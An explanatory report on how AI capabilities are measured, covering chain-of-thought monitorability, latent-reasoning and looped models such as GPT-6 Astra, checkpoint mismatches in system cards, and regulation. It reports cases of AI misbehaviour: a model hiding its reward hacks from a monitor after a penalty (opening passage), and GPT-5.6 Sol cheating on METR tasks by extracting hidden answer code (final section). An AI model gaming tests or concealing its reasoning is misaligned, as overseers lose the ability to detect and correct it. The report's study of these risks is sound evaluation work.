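- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Yet anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking.

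In a comparable Google run, the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first one. The quoted passage doesn't include the second run's hacking rate, so the 26% increase may be unrelated to the penalty.

The same could happen with a penalty for messy reasoning. A model might learn to write tidy reasoning while its answers still depended on something else, including computation in its activations that never appears as text. Its benchmark scores could then stay the same, and a developer might wrongly conclude that readable reasoning had no downside. OpenAI lists direct training pressure on chains of thought as something that could make them harder to monitor, and has committed not to apply it to its frontier reasoning models.

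## Reasoning without words: latent-reasoning models and GPT-6 Astra

Every language model does some reasoning without writing it down, which is called latent reasoning. For example, when asked to name in one word the US president in the year the Titanic sank, a model has to recall the year and then the president within its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Most models can do only a few such steps before they have to write something, so reasoning models rely on a written chain of thought. Some researchers have tried to build models that do more of these steps internally.

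If words are a poor medium for reasoning, a research version that reasoned in activations could outscore a product that had to reason in text. The product would then score lower because its reasoning had to be readable, and comparing tidy with untidy text wouldn't reveal that loss. This possibility became more practically relevant in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a technique of this kind.

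### How much a written token leaves out

The argument against reasoning in words usually starts by comparing how much information a token and the model's internal state can hold. R1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. Internally, R1 represents each position in the text with 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold 7,168 × 16 = 114,688 bits. By this count, a written token passes on about 1/6,700 of the information the model had available.

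But a model can't use anywhere near 115,000 bits. Many of the numbers vary together, and the next layer treats many slightly different sets of activations as the same. Rounding activations to half as many bits often makes little difference to a model's answers. The 17 bits are also an upper limit, since a token that the model was 50% likely to write carries only one bit.

The calculation also leaves out attention. For each token R1 writes, it saves information from its activations at every layer, and attention lets later positions read that information. The token is therefore only a small part of what passes from one step to the next.

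In an ordinary model, attention can't send information back to earlier layers. R1 has 61 layers. Suppose it works out at layer 50 that a problem calls for modular arithmetic. The next position can read this from layer 51 onward, which leaves 11 layers to act on it. If the model instead writes "use modular arithmetic", those words enter at layer 1 and all 61 layers can work on them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses this property to argue that long serial reasoning in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, must pass through the written text.

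A written token mainly adds another pass through the network. One pass through R1 allows at most 61 layers of computation in sequence, while the 8,793 thinking tokens it averaged on contest problems allow up to about 536,000. A model that reasons without words has to get its extra steps another way.

### Coconut: activations as the next input

An ordinary language model turns its last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses those scores to pick a token. It then looks up the numbers that represent that token and feeds them into the first layer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that skips these steps and feeds the last layer's activations straight back in as the next input. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", the model switches back to words and writes its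 answer.

Nobody can write example thoughts in activations, so Hao's team began with solutions written out in steps. The model first learned to write out every step. The team then replaced the first step with continuous thoughts and trained the model to predict the rest of the solution, then replaced the first two steps, and so on until only the answer was left in words. At each stage, the model learned to put into its activations whatever helped it predict the remaining text.

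They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using GSM8K, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The last two are logic tests with made-up categories, and ProsQA requires more searching among possible chains of deduction. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens or continuous thoughts in brackets.

| Test | Written chain of thought | Coconut | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.9% (25) | 34.1% (8) | 16.5% (2) |
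| ProntoQA | 98.8% (93) | 99.8% (9) | 93.8% (3) |
| ProsQA | 77.5% (49) | 97.0% (14) | 76.7% (8) |

Coconut did worse than written reasoning on mathematics and much better on ProsQA, and it used far fewer steps on all three tests. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the fact that writing a token commits the model to one option. If two lines of deduction look about equally promising, a model that reasons in writing has to choose one, but activations can represent both until one fails.

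Another result in the same paper weakens that explanation. A model trained on the same schedule but without continuous thoughts still scored about 95% on ProsQA, so most of the improvement there seems to come from gradually removing the written steps during training. On GSM8K, the version without continuous thoughts scored only about 22%, so the thoughts did help with mathematics, though less than written steps did.

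Coconut might have done better on GSM8K with as many steps as the written solutions had, but more steps make training harder. Ordinary fine-tuning can process every token of a written solution at once, because the text is known in advance. But each continuous thought depends on the one before, so the passes have to run one after another, which developers of large models have a strong reason to avoid.

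### Recurrent depth: the same layers several times

The other design adds steps within a single token. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters (Geiping et al., 2025), has three parts. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers processes it repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction. With 32 passes through the middle block, the text goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

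Each pass receives the previous pass's output along with the original input, so the question stays available at every step. During training, the team varied the number of passes at random, with an average of 32. This lets a user choose how much computation the model uses for each token at run time. Unlike Coconut, the method needs no examples of step-by-step reasoning, because the model can learn from ordinary text.

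Huginn scored higher with more passes, and its scores on harder tasks took more passes to level off. It solved essentially no GSM8K problems with one pass and up to about 42% with 32, depending on the prompt and how strictly the answers were marked. Because the model also wrote out its steps in that test, the result shows that deeper processing of each token helps a model reason, but doesn't show whether it could replace the written steps.

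In a looped transformer, the number of loops works like an effort setting that doesn't show up in the token count. Outsiders could see from o3-preview's token counts how much more computation went into its best ARC-AGI-1 score. But if a developer tested a looped model with 32 loops and sold it with four, both versions could write chains of thought of the same length, and outsiders couldn't tell from the token counts that the computation differed.

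### What looping gains for the same compute

Looping requires extra computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 model that runs its 22 layers twice. It needs no more memory than a 22-layer model but almost twice the computation. Nanbeige's developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off. More passes barely improved the model and made training much slower and more expensive.

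A fair test would compare a looped model with an ordinary one that uses the same amount of computation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) includes a summary of such research, written by Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to the summary, researchers have long found that, for the same compute, increasing the number of parameters works better than increasing the number of loops. It also says that in a 2026 experiment by Fu and colleagues, plain looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. The post's author had not read most of the papers, so these details should be treated with some caution.

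The same post quotes an estimate that running a block twice helps about as much as giving it 1.38 times as many parameters. The second run roughly doubles the block's computation. A developer could use that computation for a block with twice as many parameters and would probably get a better model. Looping makes more sense when memory is the constraint.

Loopie, from July 2026, is the largest looped model in the summary. It has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and makes only two passes. Its developers, Gao and colleagues, say it overcomes the usual disadvantage of loops. One reader of the paper attributed Loopie's advantage to more efficient use of memory, which made it about 30% faster than an equivalent model without shared layers. The speedup is useful, but it isn't evidence that activations are a better medium for reasoning than words.

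These comparisons mostly concern how well looped models learn from text. They don't test looping against a longer chain of thought that uses the same compute, which is the choice a developer of reasoning models would face. The models tested are also much smaller than Astra.

### What is known about Astra's design

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and would lead Astra and similar models to reveal less of their thinking. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article described a looped transformer similar to Huginn. It also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

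Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the reporting was confused. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His statement leaves open whether Astra repeats its layers. If it does, the number of loops is probably small, and the post's author guesses three or four.

Raschka considers looping a minor change. Repeating layers adds computation before each token, just as having more layers does, so on this view a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to understand than a 64-layer model that runs once. Looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may need to write fewer intermediate steps, as may any larger model.

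There are at least three objections to relying on the limit OpenAI gave. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Astra's number of loops could be adjustable and currently set low. An ordinary model's depth is fixed once it is built, but a looped model might be run deeper with little or no extra training.

The limit may also be too high to matter much. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, consulted specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what networks of a given depth can compute. They told him that a depth limit rules out little unless it is very low, and Irving argued that a depth in the hundreds is no real limit.

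A limit on depth for each token may not apply to the whole answer. In some looped designs, the early passes for one token can use activations saved from the last pass for a previous token. Information could then return to the start of the network without becoming a word, which can't happen in an ordinary transformer. In his statement, Pachocki didn't say how Astra stores its activations, or whether the depth he gave was for one token or a full answer.

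### Astra's scores without a chain of thought

Outsiders can't inspect Astra's layers, but they can test how well it answers without writing anything first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a test on 37 benchmarks without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). The testers told Astra to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and OpenAI's software reported that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares some of Astra's percentage scores with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

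| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 points higher on average. The set-ups differed slightly, since GPT-5.5 had a different prompt and eight attempts per question, while Astra had one attempt. These differences are unlikely to explain gains of 40 or 60 points.

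The ARC-AGI-1 score isn't comparable to the 87.5% that o3-preview got with 1,024 long attempts per task, though it is higher. ARC Prize requires a complete grid as the answer. In these tests, the answer was a single token, so the testers must have adapted the puzzles, which may have made them much easier.

The ability is uneven. Astra still gets most Sudoku and KenKen puzzles wrong when it can't write. Both kinds of puzzle require keeping track of many constraints and going back when a guess fails.

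### From scores to minutes

Researchers often summarize such results as a time horizon. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) defines this as the time a person typically needs for tasks the model gets right half the time. If a model solves most one-minute problems, half of the three-minute ones and few that take an hour, its horizon is three minutes. GPT-5.5's estimated horizon is also three minutes, with a confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour.

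The testers' best guess for Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, but the figure depends heavily on how they handled a shortage of hard questions. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the standard method gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, mostly because there were too few long tasks for Astra to fail. The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes.

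A note in the same analysis suggests a much lower figure. The 16 benchmarks that individually gave a usable horizon had horizons from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, and the median of two to three minutes is no better than GPT-5.5's overall result. This median understates Astra's improvement because it omits the tests that were easiest for Astra, but it is a good reason to trust the individual scores more than any single number of minutes.

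The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. Exposure to the problems could have inflated that figure. To rule this out, another researcher wrote 24 new questions and gave them to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at least 20 times each. To answer one question, the model had to identify Belgrade's airport, recall the inventor it is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol scored zero. When the model also had to work out the river from Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%.

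Memorization can't easily explain these results, so Astra seems to chain together more steps internally than its predecessors. But it fails at questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so its half-hour horizon on mathematics doesn't carry over to every kind of problem.

### Computation without content

The testers also added meaningless text to the questions, namely the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. With 500 of these numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points, from 77% to about 90%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute, and the last position can use the results through attention.

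This kind of filler adds parallel computation but no extra sequential steps, because Astra reads the whole question before producing anything. So a longer text helps a model partly by giving it more room to compute. Filler doesn't help on every task. It added about 4 points on GPQA Diamond, but ten numbers of filler lowered the score on a test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

These tests don't show how much Astra's scores fall without written reasoning, because they don't include its scores on the same questions with a full chain of thought. Switching off written reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's AIME score by 50 points. Astra's drop on similar problems may well be smaller. If so, its developers could offer quick replies that score closer to the announced results, and the gap between effort settings would shrink for a reason unrelated to chat training.

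### Better prediction and hidden reasoning

Astra's improvement might come from looping or from Astra being a better model overall. OpenAI favors the second explanation. In November 2026 it published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which reports that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improved this ability.

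Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average cross-entropy loss per token)

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 50% lowers the perplexity to 2. Better prediction plausibly requires more hidden reasoning because people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may go straight from one equation to another, and a model can predict the second only by doing the missing algebra within its activations. Training on enough such text rewards the model for learning to do that algebra.

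draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. Correlation alone can't show that better prediction causes the improvement. Base models with low perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, and extra layers would help a model reason silently in any case. The same post argues that changes in architecture, such as the looping reported in Astra, can increase the ability further.

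A model's depth, or number of layers, may greatly affect how long a task it can do without writing. In experiments with open models, that length doubled when the number of layers rose by a factor of 1.3, although *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* warns that several other factors could have affected this figure. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers could do tasks about six times as long. A repeated layer is probably less useful than a new one, but if they were equally useful, even a model within OpenAI's stated limit could have gained much of Astra's advantage from depth.

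*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a general measure of progress that developers could share. If Pachocki is right, and hidden reasoning improves as perplexity falls, each generation of models will be able to do more without writing out their reasoning, whether or not developers loop their layers. The ability would also come mostly from pretraining, so a research version and a chat version built on the same base should both have it, unless later training weakens it.

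### Turning a latent reasoner into a readable one

To test how writing out its reasoning affects a latent reasoner's scores, a researcher could make two copies of a model trained to use many loops. One copy would be trained to write out its steps while using few loops. The other would get the same amount of training on the same problems, but would keep its loops and write only the answer. If both used equal computation per question, the difference in scores would show how much the switch to words had lowered or raised performance.

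Coconut replaced written reasoning steps with activations, which is close to this experiment in reverse. On GSM8K, the model scored about 9 points lower and used a third as many steps. Restoring the written steps would raise the score on that kind of problem. However, the model was GPT-2, which is so small that the result may not apply to models that are much better at reasoning internally.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, with more of its thinking appearing in the text. But the smaller model uses more computation in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. A developer could accept it without lowering the model's score on any benchmark.

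Latent reasoning doesn't explain the gaps in DeepSeek's or Qwen's results, because those research versions wrote out their reasoning too. ARC Prize's token counts show that o3-preview also wrote at great length. A future research version could reason without words and lose ability when its developer makes that reasoning readable, but nothing in the evidence from o3 or Deep Think suggests this happened with either model.

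### The worry about oversight

Reasoning that stays in activations is much harder for developers to check than a written chain of thought. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports fears that Astra is a dangerous step toward opaque reasoning, and Pachocki's reply that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind. Pachocki also conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a similar conclusion from the institute's tests of unreleased models.

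## Which model was tested: evaluating released and internal versions

A research version's benchmark score can make a product look better than it is, as happened with o3 and Deep Think. This mostly harms customers. A product's score can also make its developer look weaker than it is, because the developer may already have a stronger model that outsiders can't use. That error matters more to governments and safety researchers, who want to know what the strongest models can do before the public gets them.

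Both errors are easy to make when several models share a name, or when one model runs at several effort settings.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, with a system card, a document reporting the model's safety tests. Readers soon noticed that o1 scored below the earlier o1-preview on some of those tests. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, suspected that OpenAI had cut the model's thinking time or "over-quantized" it, meaning stored its weights with too few bits. Either change would have saved money but made the model less capable.

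An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had run some of the benchmarks in the o1 system card on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released o1. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the exchange and argues that the card mostly describes a different model.

OpenAI (2024) gave readers little warning of this in the original card, writing only that scores for the production model "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. According to a later edition, OpenAI tested the released model for disallowed content but used a "near-final" checkpoint for outside red teaming and for its Preparedness tests, which look for dangerous capabilities. So the blogger's title went too far, but the criticism was right about the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk.

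According to the later edition, the two checkpoints had the same base model, and the training between them improved how well o1 followed formats and instructions. This is typical chat training, and Roon's account implies that it raised some scores, though he gave no figures. That is plausible for tests that require a model to use tools and submit its work in a set format, since a model that ignores the format fails however well it reasons.

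Testing a weaker checkpoint is a serious mistake when the aim is to rule out danger. A low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge is reassuring only if the released model couldn't do much better.

OpenAI still sometimes tests near-final checkpoints, but it now says so more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that model's August update, states that all the cybersecurity results come from "near-final, representative checkpoints". It adds that OpenAI did no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and the launch models. That doesn't rule out the kind of indirect improvement Roon described.

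### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website that ranks chat models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess, in which a model's expected share of votes against a rival depends on its lead, d:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

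When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. Meta noted in the announcement that the rating was for an experimental version "optimized for conversationality". The version it released for download was a different one. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the tested model to appeal to voters. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd.

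The announced, experimental version of Llama 4 had more chat tuning than the public one. In the more than 2,000 votes that LMArena published, it tended to write long, excited replies full of emoji. Its high rating therefore misled people who downloaded the public version. The rating shows how much chat training can raise a score when the test measures what people like, but it isn't evidence that chat training weakens reasoning. The votes also don't show whether the experimental version was worse at mathematics than the public one.

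Some critics went further and accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied this and attributed the model's uneven quality to hosting services that needed a few days to set it up properly. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, no single version of Llama 4 achieved all the announced scores.

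### GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting

In July 2026 there were reports that OpenAI had lowered the reasoning setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, after releasing it. Such a change could lower scores without changing the model's weights. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, the released o3 scored 12 points lower at low effort than at medium.

Outsiders can't easily confirm a change like this, because a model's answers vary between attempts and a few bad ones can look like a decline. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six effort levels from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. A customer who has seen scores from the highest setting and leaves the model at medium may be disappointed even if OpenAI never changed anything.

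Anthropic has confirmed making a change of this kind. On March 4, 2026, it lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff", on April 7 after users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. The change did not affect the company's API, through which other software uses its models. A benchmark run through the API during those five weeks would not have detected the change, even though Claude Code users were getting less reasoning unless they changed the setting themselves.

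By August, there were also two different models named GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version and a slider for effort, but kept the July version in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work. The August system card compares them on two biology tests, both at maximum effort:

| Test | July version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target (four attempts) | 7.6% | 5.27% |
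| Designing DNA that binds better than a standard program's design (one attempt) | 13.7% | 12.55% |

The version for ChatGPT scored lower on both tests, as we would expect if chat training reduced performance. But the gap on the second test is only 1.15 points, and with 550 tasks the standard error of the difference is about 2 points before counting other sources of noise. The gap on the first test is also within the range of chance if that test has about one task for each of the 492 binding sites in its data. Both scores are low enough that the tests provide little evidence about reasoning in general.

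For the same card, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the slider's lowest effort setting, because most people use the model that way, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice makes sense by itself, but the card therefore lacks safety scores for people who use the highest setting and capability scores for people who use the lowest.

Settings can also make a model score higher than it did in an official test. The Decoder reports that Sol reached 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with two API settings, one that retained its earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored lower, at 30.2%. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted that developers might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

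### How far ahead the internal models are

In July 2025, two days before Google announced its gold-medal result, OpenAI said that one of its models had also scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medalists had graded the proofs for the company. Alexander Wei, who led the project, described the system as "an experimental research model" and said that OpenAI did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, repeated this because GPT-5 was about to come out and people might have expected it to be the olympiad model.

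The wait was shorter a year later. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, mathematicians had made no progress on any of the ten for at least a decade. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its best public model during the few weeks before the release would have missed a large advance.

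OpenAI said the tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at Sol's API rates. At the $20 per million output tokens now listed for Sol, that is roughly 100 million tokens, or 10 million per problem. By comparison, the o3 preview used 57 million tokens on each colored-grid puzzle in its most expensive run. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had also tried other famous problems without success, but had not spent much on each and could use much more computation. So the internal model may have been capable of more than these results show.

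On October 6, OpenAI published a broad range of new mathematical results from an unreleased internal model. For many of the proofs, it also supplied versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful option for subscribers, and says the company is working to release the model responsibly.

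With the o3 preview, much of the gap between the announcement and the product came from computation that OpenAI never offered to customers. In October, the obstacle was access to the model, since a subscriber could tolerate a three-hour wait, even though that is long for a chat reply.

Readers of the October results also need to know how many problems the model attempted, and OpenAI published statistics on this. A list of successes resembles a score from the best of many attempts, except that the attempts were at different problems. Without the number of failures, a mathematician can't tell how likely the model is to solve a particular problem.

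### Newer models and chat training

Internal models usually differ from public ones in more than the training that turns a model into a product. They may also have a better base model, more reinforcement learning and several more months of research behind them, so the lack of product training may not be why they are ahead.

Suppose an internal model solves 60% of a set of problems and the current chat product solves 40%. Before its chat training, the product might have solved 35%, 40% or 45%. All three are compatible with the 20-point gap, because the internal model is not an earlier checkpoint of the product. Similarly, if next year's product solves 70%, chat training may still have lowered its score from 75%.

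The best comparison would be between an internal model and the product that OpenAI later makes from it. A list of ten solved problems is not a benchmark score, so it isn't enough to compare the internal Astra with the released one. Giving the released model the same ten problems wouldn't be a fair test, because the solutions and walkthroughs of the model's reasoning are now public, and later training data may include them. A fair test needs problems that neither version has seen, and someone has to set them aside before the announcement.

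### A test that would separate the causes

Only a commercial model's developer can run the full test, because it requires checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. The developer would give every checkpoint the same new questions, using the same software and the chat template that each checkpoint learned in training. Each checkpoint would answer every question several times at a few fixed token budgets, and then at its normal budget in the laboratory or the product.

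The scores in this table are invented. They describe a research checkpoint that normally gets 100,000 tokens per question and a chat version that normally gets 8,000.

| Checkpoint (invented scores) | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research version | 55% | 70% | **78%** |
| After chat fine-tuning | 60% | 69% | 76% |
| Chat version, after preference and safety training | **58%** | 66% | 73% |

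The public would see only the two scores in bold, which are 20 points apart. When both versions get 100,000 tokens, the chat version trails by 5 points, so its smaller budget accounts for the other 15. But when both get 8,000 tokens, the chat version leads by 3 because, unlike the research version, it has learned to be brief. On that comparison, the smaller budget lowers the score by 23 points and the chat training raises it by 3.

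Both calculations are correct. The effect of chat training depends on how long the model is allowed to think, so a single figure for the alignment tax would be misleading here. A customer who always uses the short budget is better off with the chat version, while a mathematician with a hard problem and plenty of time would prefer the research version.

The middle row helps show where the loss occurs. At 32,000 tokens, chat fine-tuning lowers the score by 1 point, and preference and safety training then lowers it by another 3. A developer trying to recover those points would look at preference and safety training first.

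Whether a 4-point loss is real depends on the statistics. Suppose there are 400 questions and eight attempts at each. For each question, the analyst takes the share of attempts the research version got right and subtracts the chat version's share. If these differences average 4 points and have a standard deviation of 30, then:

- standard error = 30 ÷ √400 = 1.5 points
- 95% confidence interval = 4 ± 2.9, or about 1 to 7 points

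The loss is probably real, though its size is uncertain. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared only the two averages could easily get a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from about −1.5 to 9.5. With the 30 questions of one year's AIME, even the paired standard error would be about 5.5 points, too large to detect a loss of this size.

A cap on tokens doesn't guarantee that the two versions reason for equally long, because the chat version may have learned to stop early. The developer should therefore report how many tokens each version used, and repeat the test using software that removes the end-of-reasoning marker, so that the model has to continue.

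Two more runs would complete the test. Sending the same questions through the public app would reveal any loss from the system prompt, compression of the weights or a lower effort setting. Giving a copy of the research version the same amount of extra training, but on more reasoning problems, would show whether the chat examples lowered the score or whether any further training would have. If the product is a different or smaller model, the developer would have to train that model through the same stages, since comparing checkpoints from two models would again mix the effects of size and training.

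Outsiders can do most of this with open models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. For closed models, they can repeat only the last step, asking the public app the same private questions every week and recording the scores and response times. This could catch a change like the one in Claude Code, but it would not explain a gap.

### What the rules require

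California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger developers releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it has to publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Changing a model's default reasoning effort doesn't alter its weights, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification.

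SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must explain in a public framework how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Because the summaries go to officials, the public learns little from them about how far internal models are ahead of released ones.

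Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time it goes on the market. It also asks them to test these models thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating their capabilities, and with tools and software like those people will use. This addresses the problem with o1's tests, in which a checkpoint that followed instructions poorly may have looked less capable than it was.

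The Code deals with internal models less directly. Signatories agree to assess risks at set points during development, and the Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, which may happen before release. But most of its duties begin when a model goes on the European market, and the Act exempts research and prototyping before then.

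Both sets of rules focus on severe risks rather than advertising, and neither requires a company that announces a record mathematics score to say which checkpoint, effort setting or number of attempts produced it. Meta's note about "conversationality" disclosed more than these rules would have required for a leaderboard rating, but it still misled people.

### What outside evaluators get to test

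Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested o1 before its release, but the system card says only that they had "a version" of the model. Epoch AI had no access to Google's gold-medal system when it tested Deep Think. ARC Prize tested the o3 preview, which is why the gap between that model and the released version became known.

Access to GPT-5.6 Sol was better. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR doesn't define "railfree", but it presumably means without the usual safety restrictions. Such a version helps evaluators tell refusal from inability, since a model scores zero on a dangerous task whether it declines or fails. OpenAI also supplied instructions for running Sol in the software that powers Codex. Signatories to the EU's Code are asked to give independent evaluators similar access,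 including the most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures.

Knowing exactly which model it had tested did not give METR a clear result. It tried to estimate Sol's time horizon on software tasks. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the cheating counts:

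| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend.

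METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also warns that a future model might appear better behaved only because it has learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule that out, which they don't get when they test a model shortly before release.
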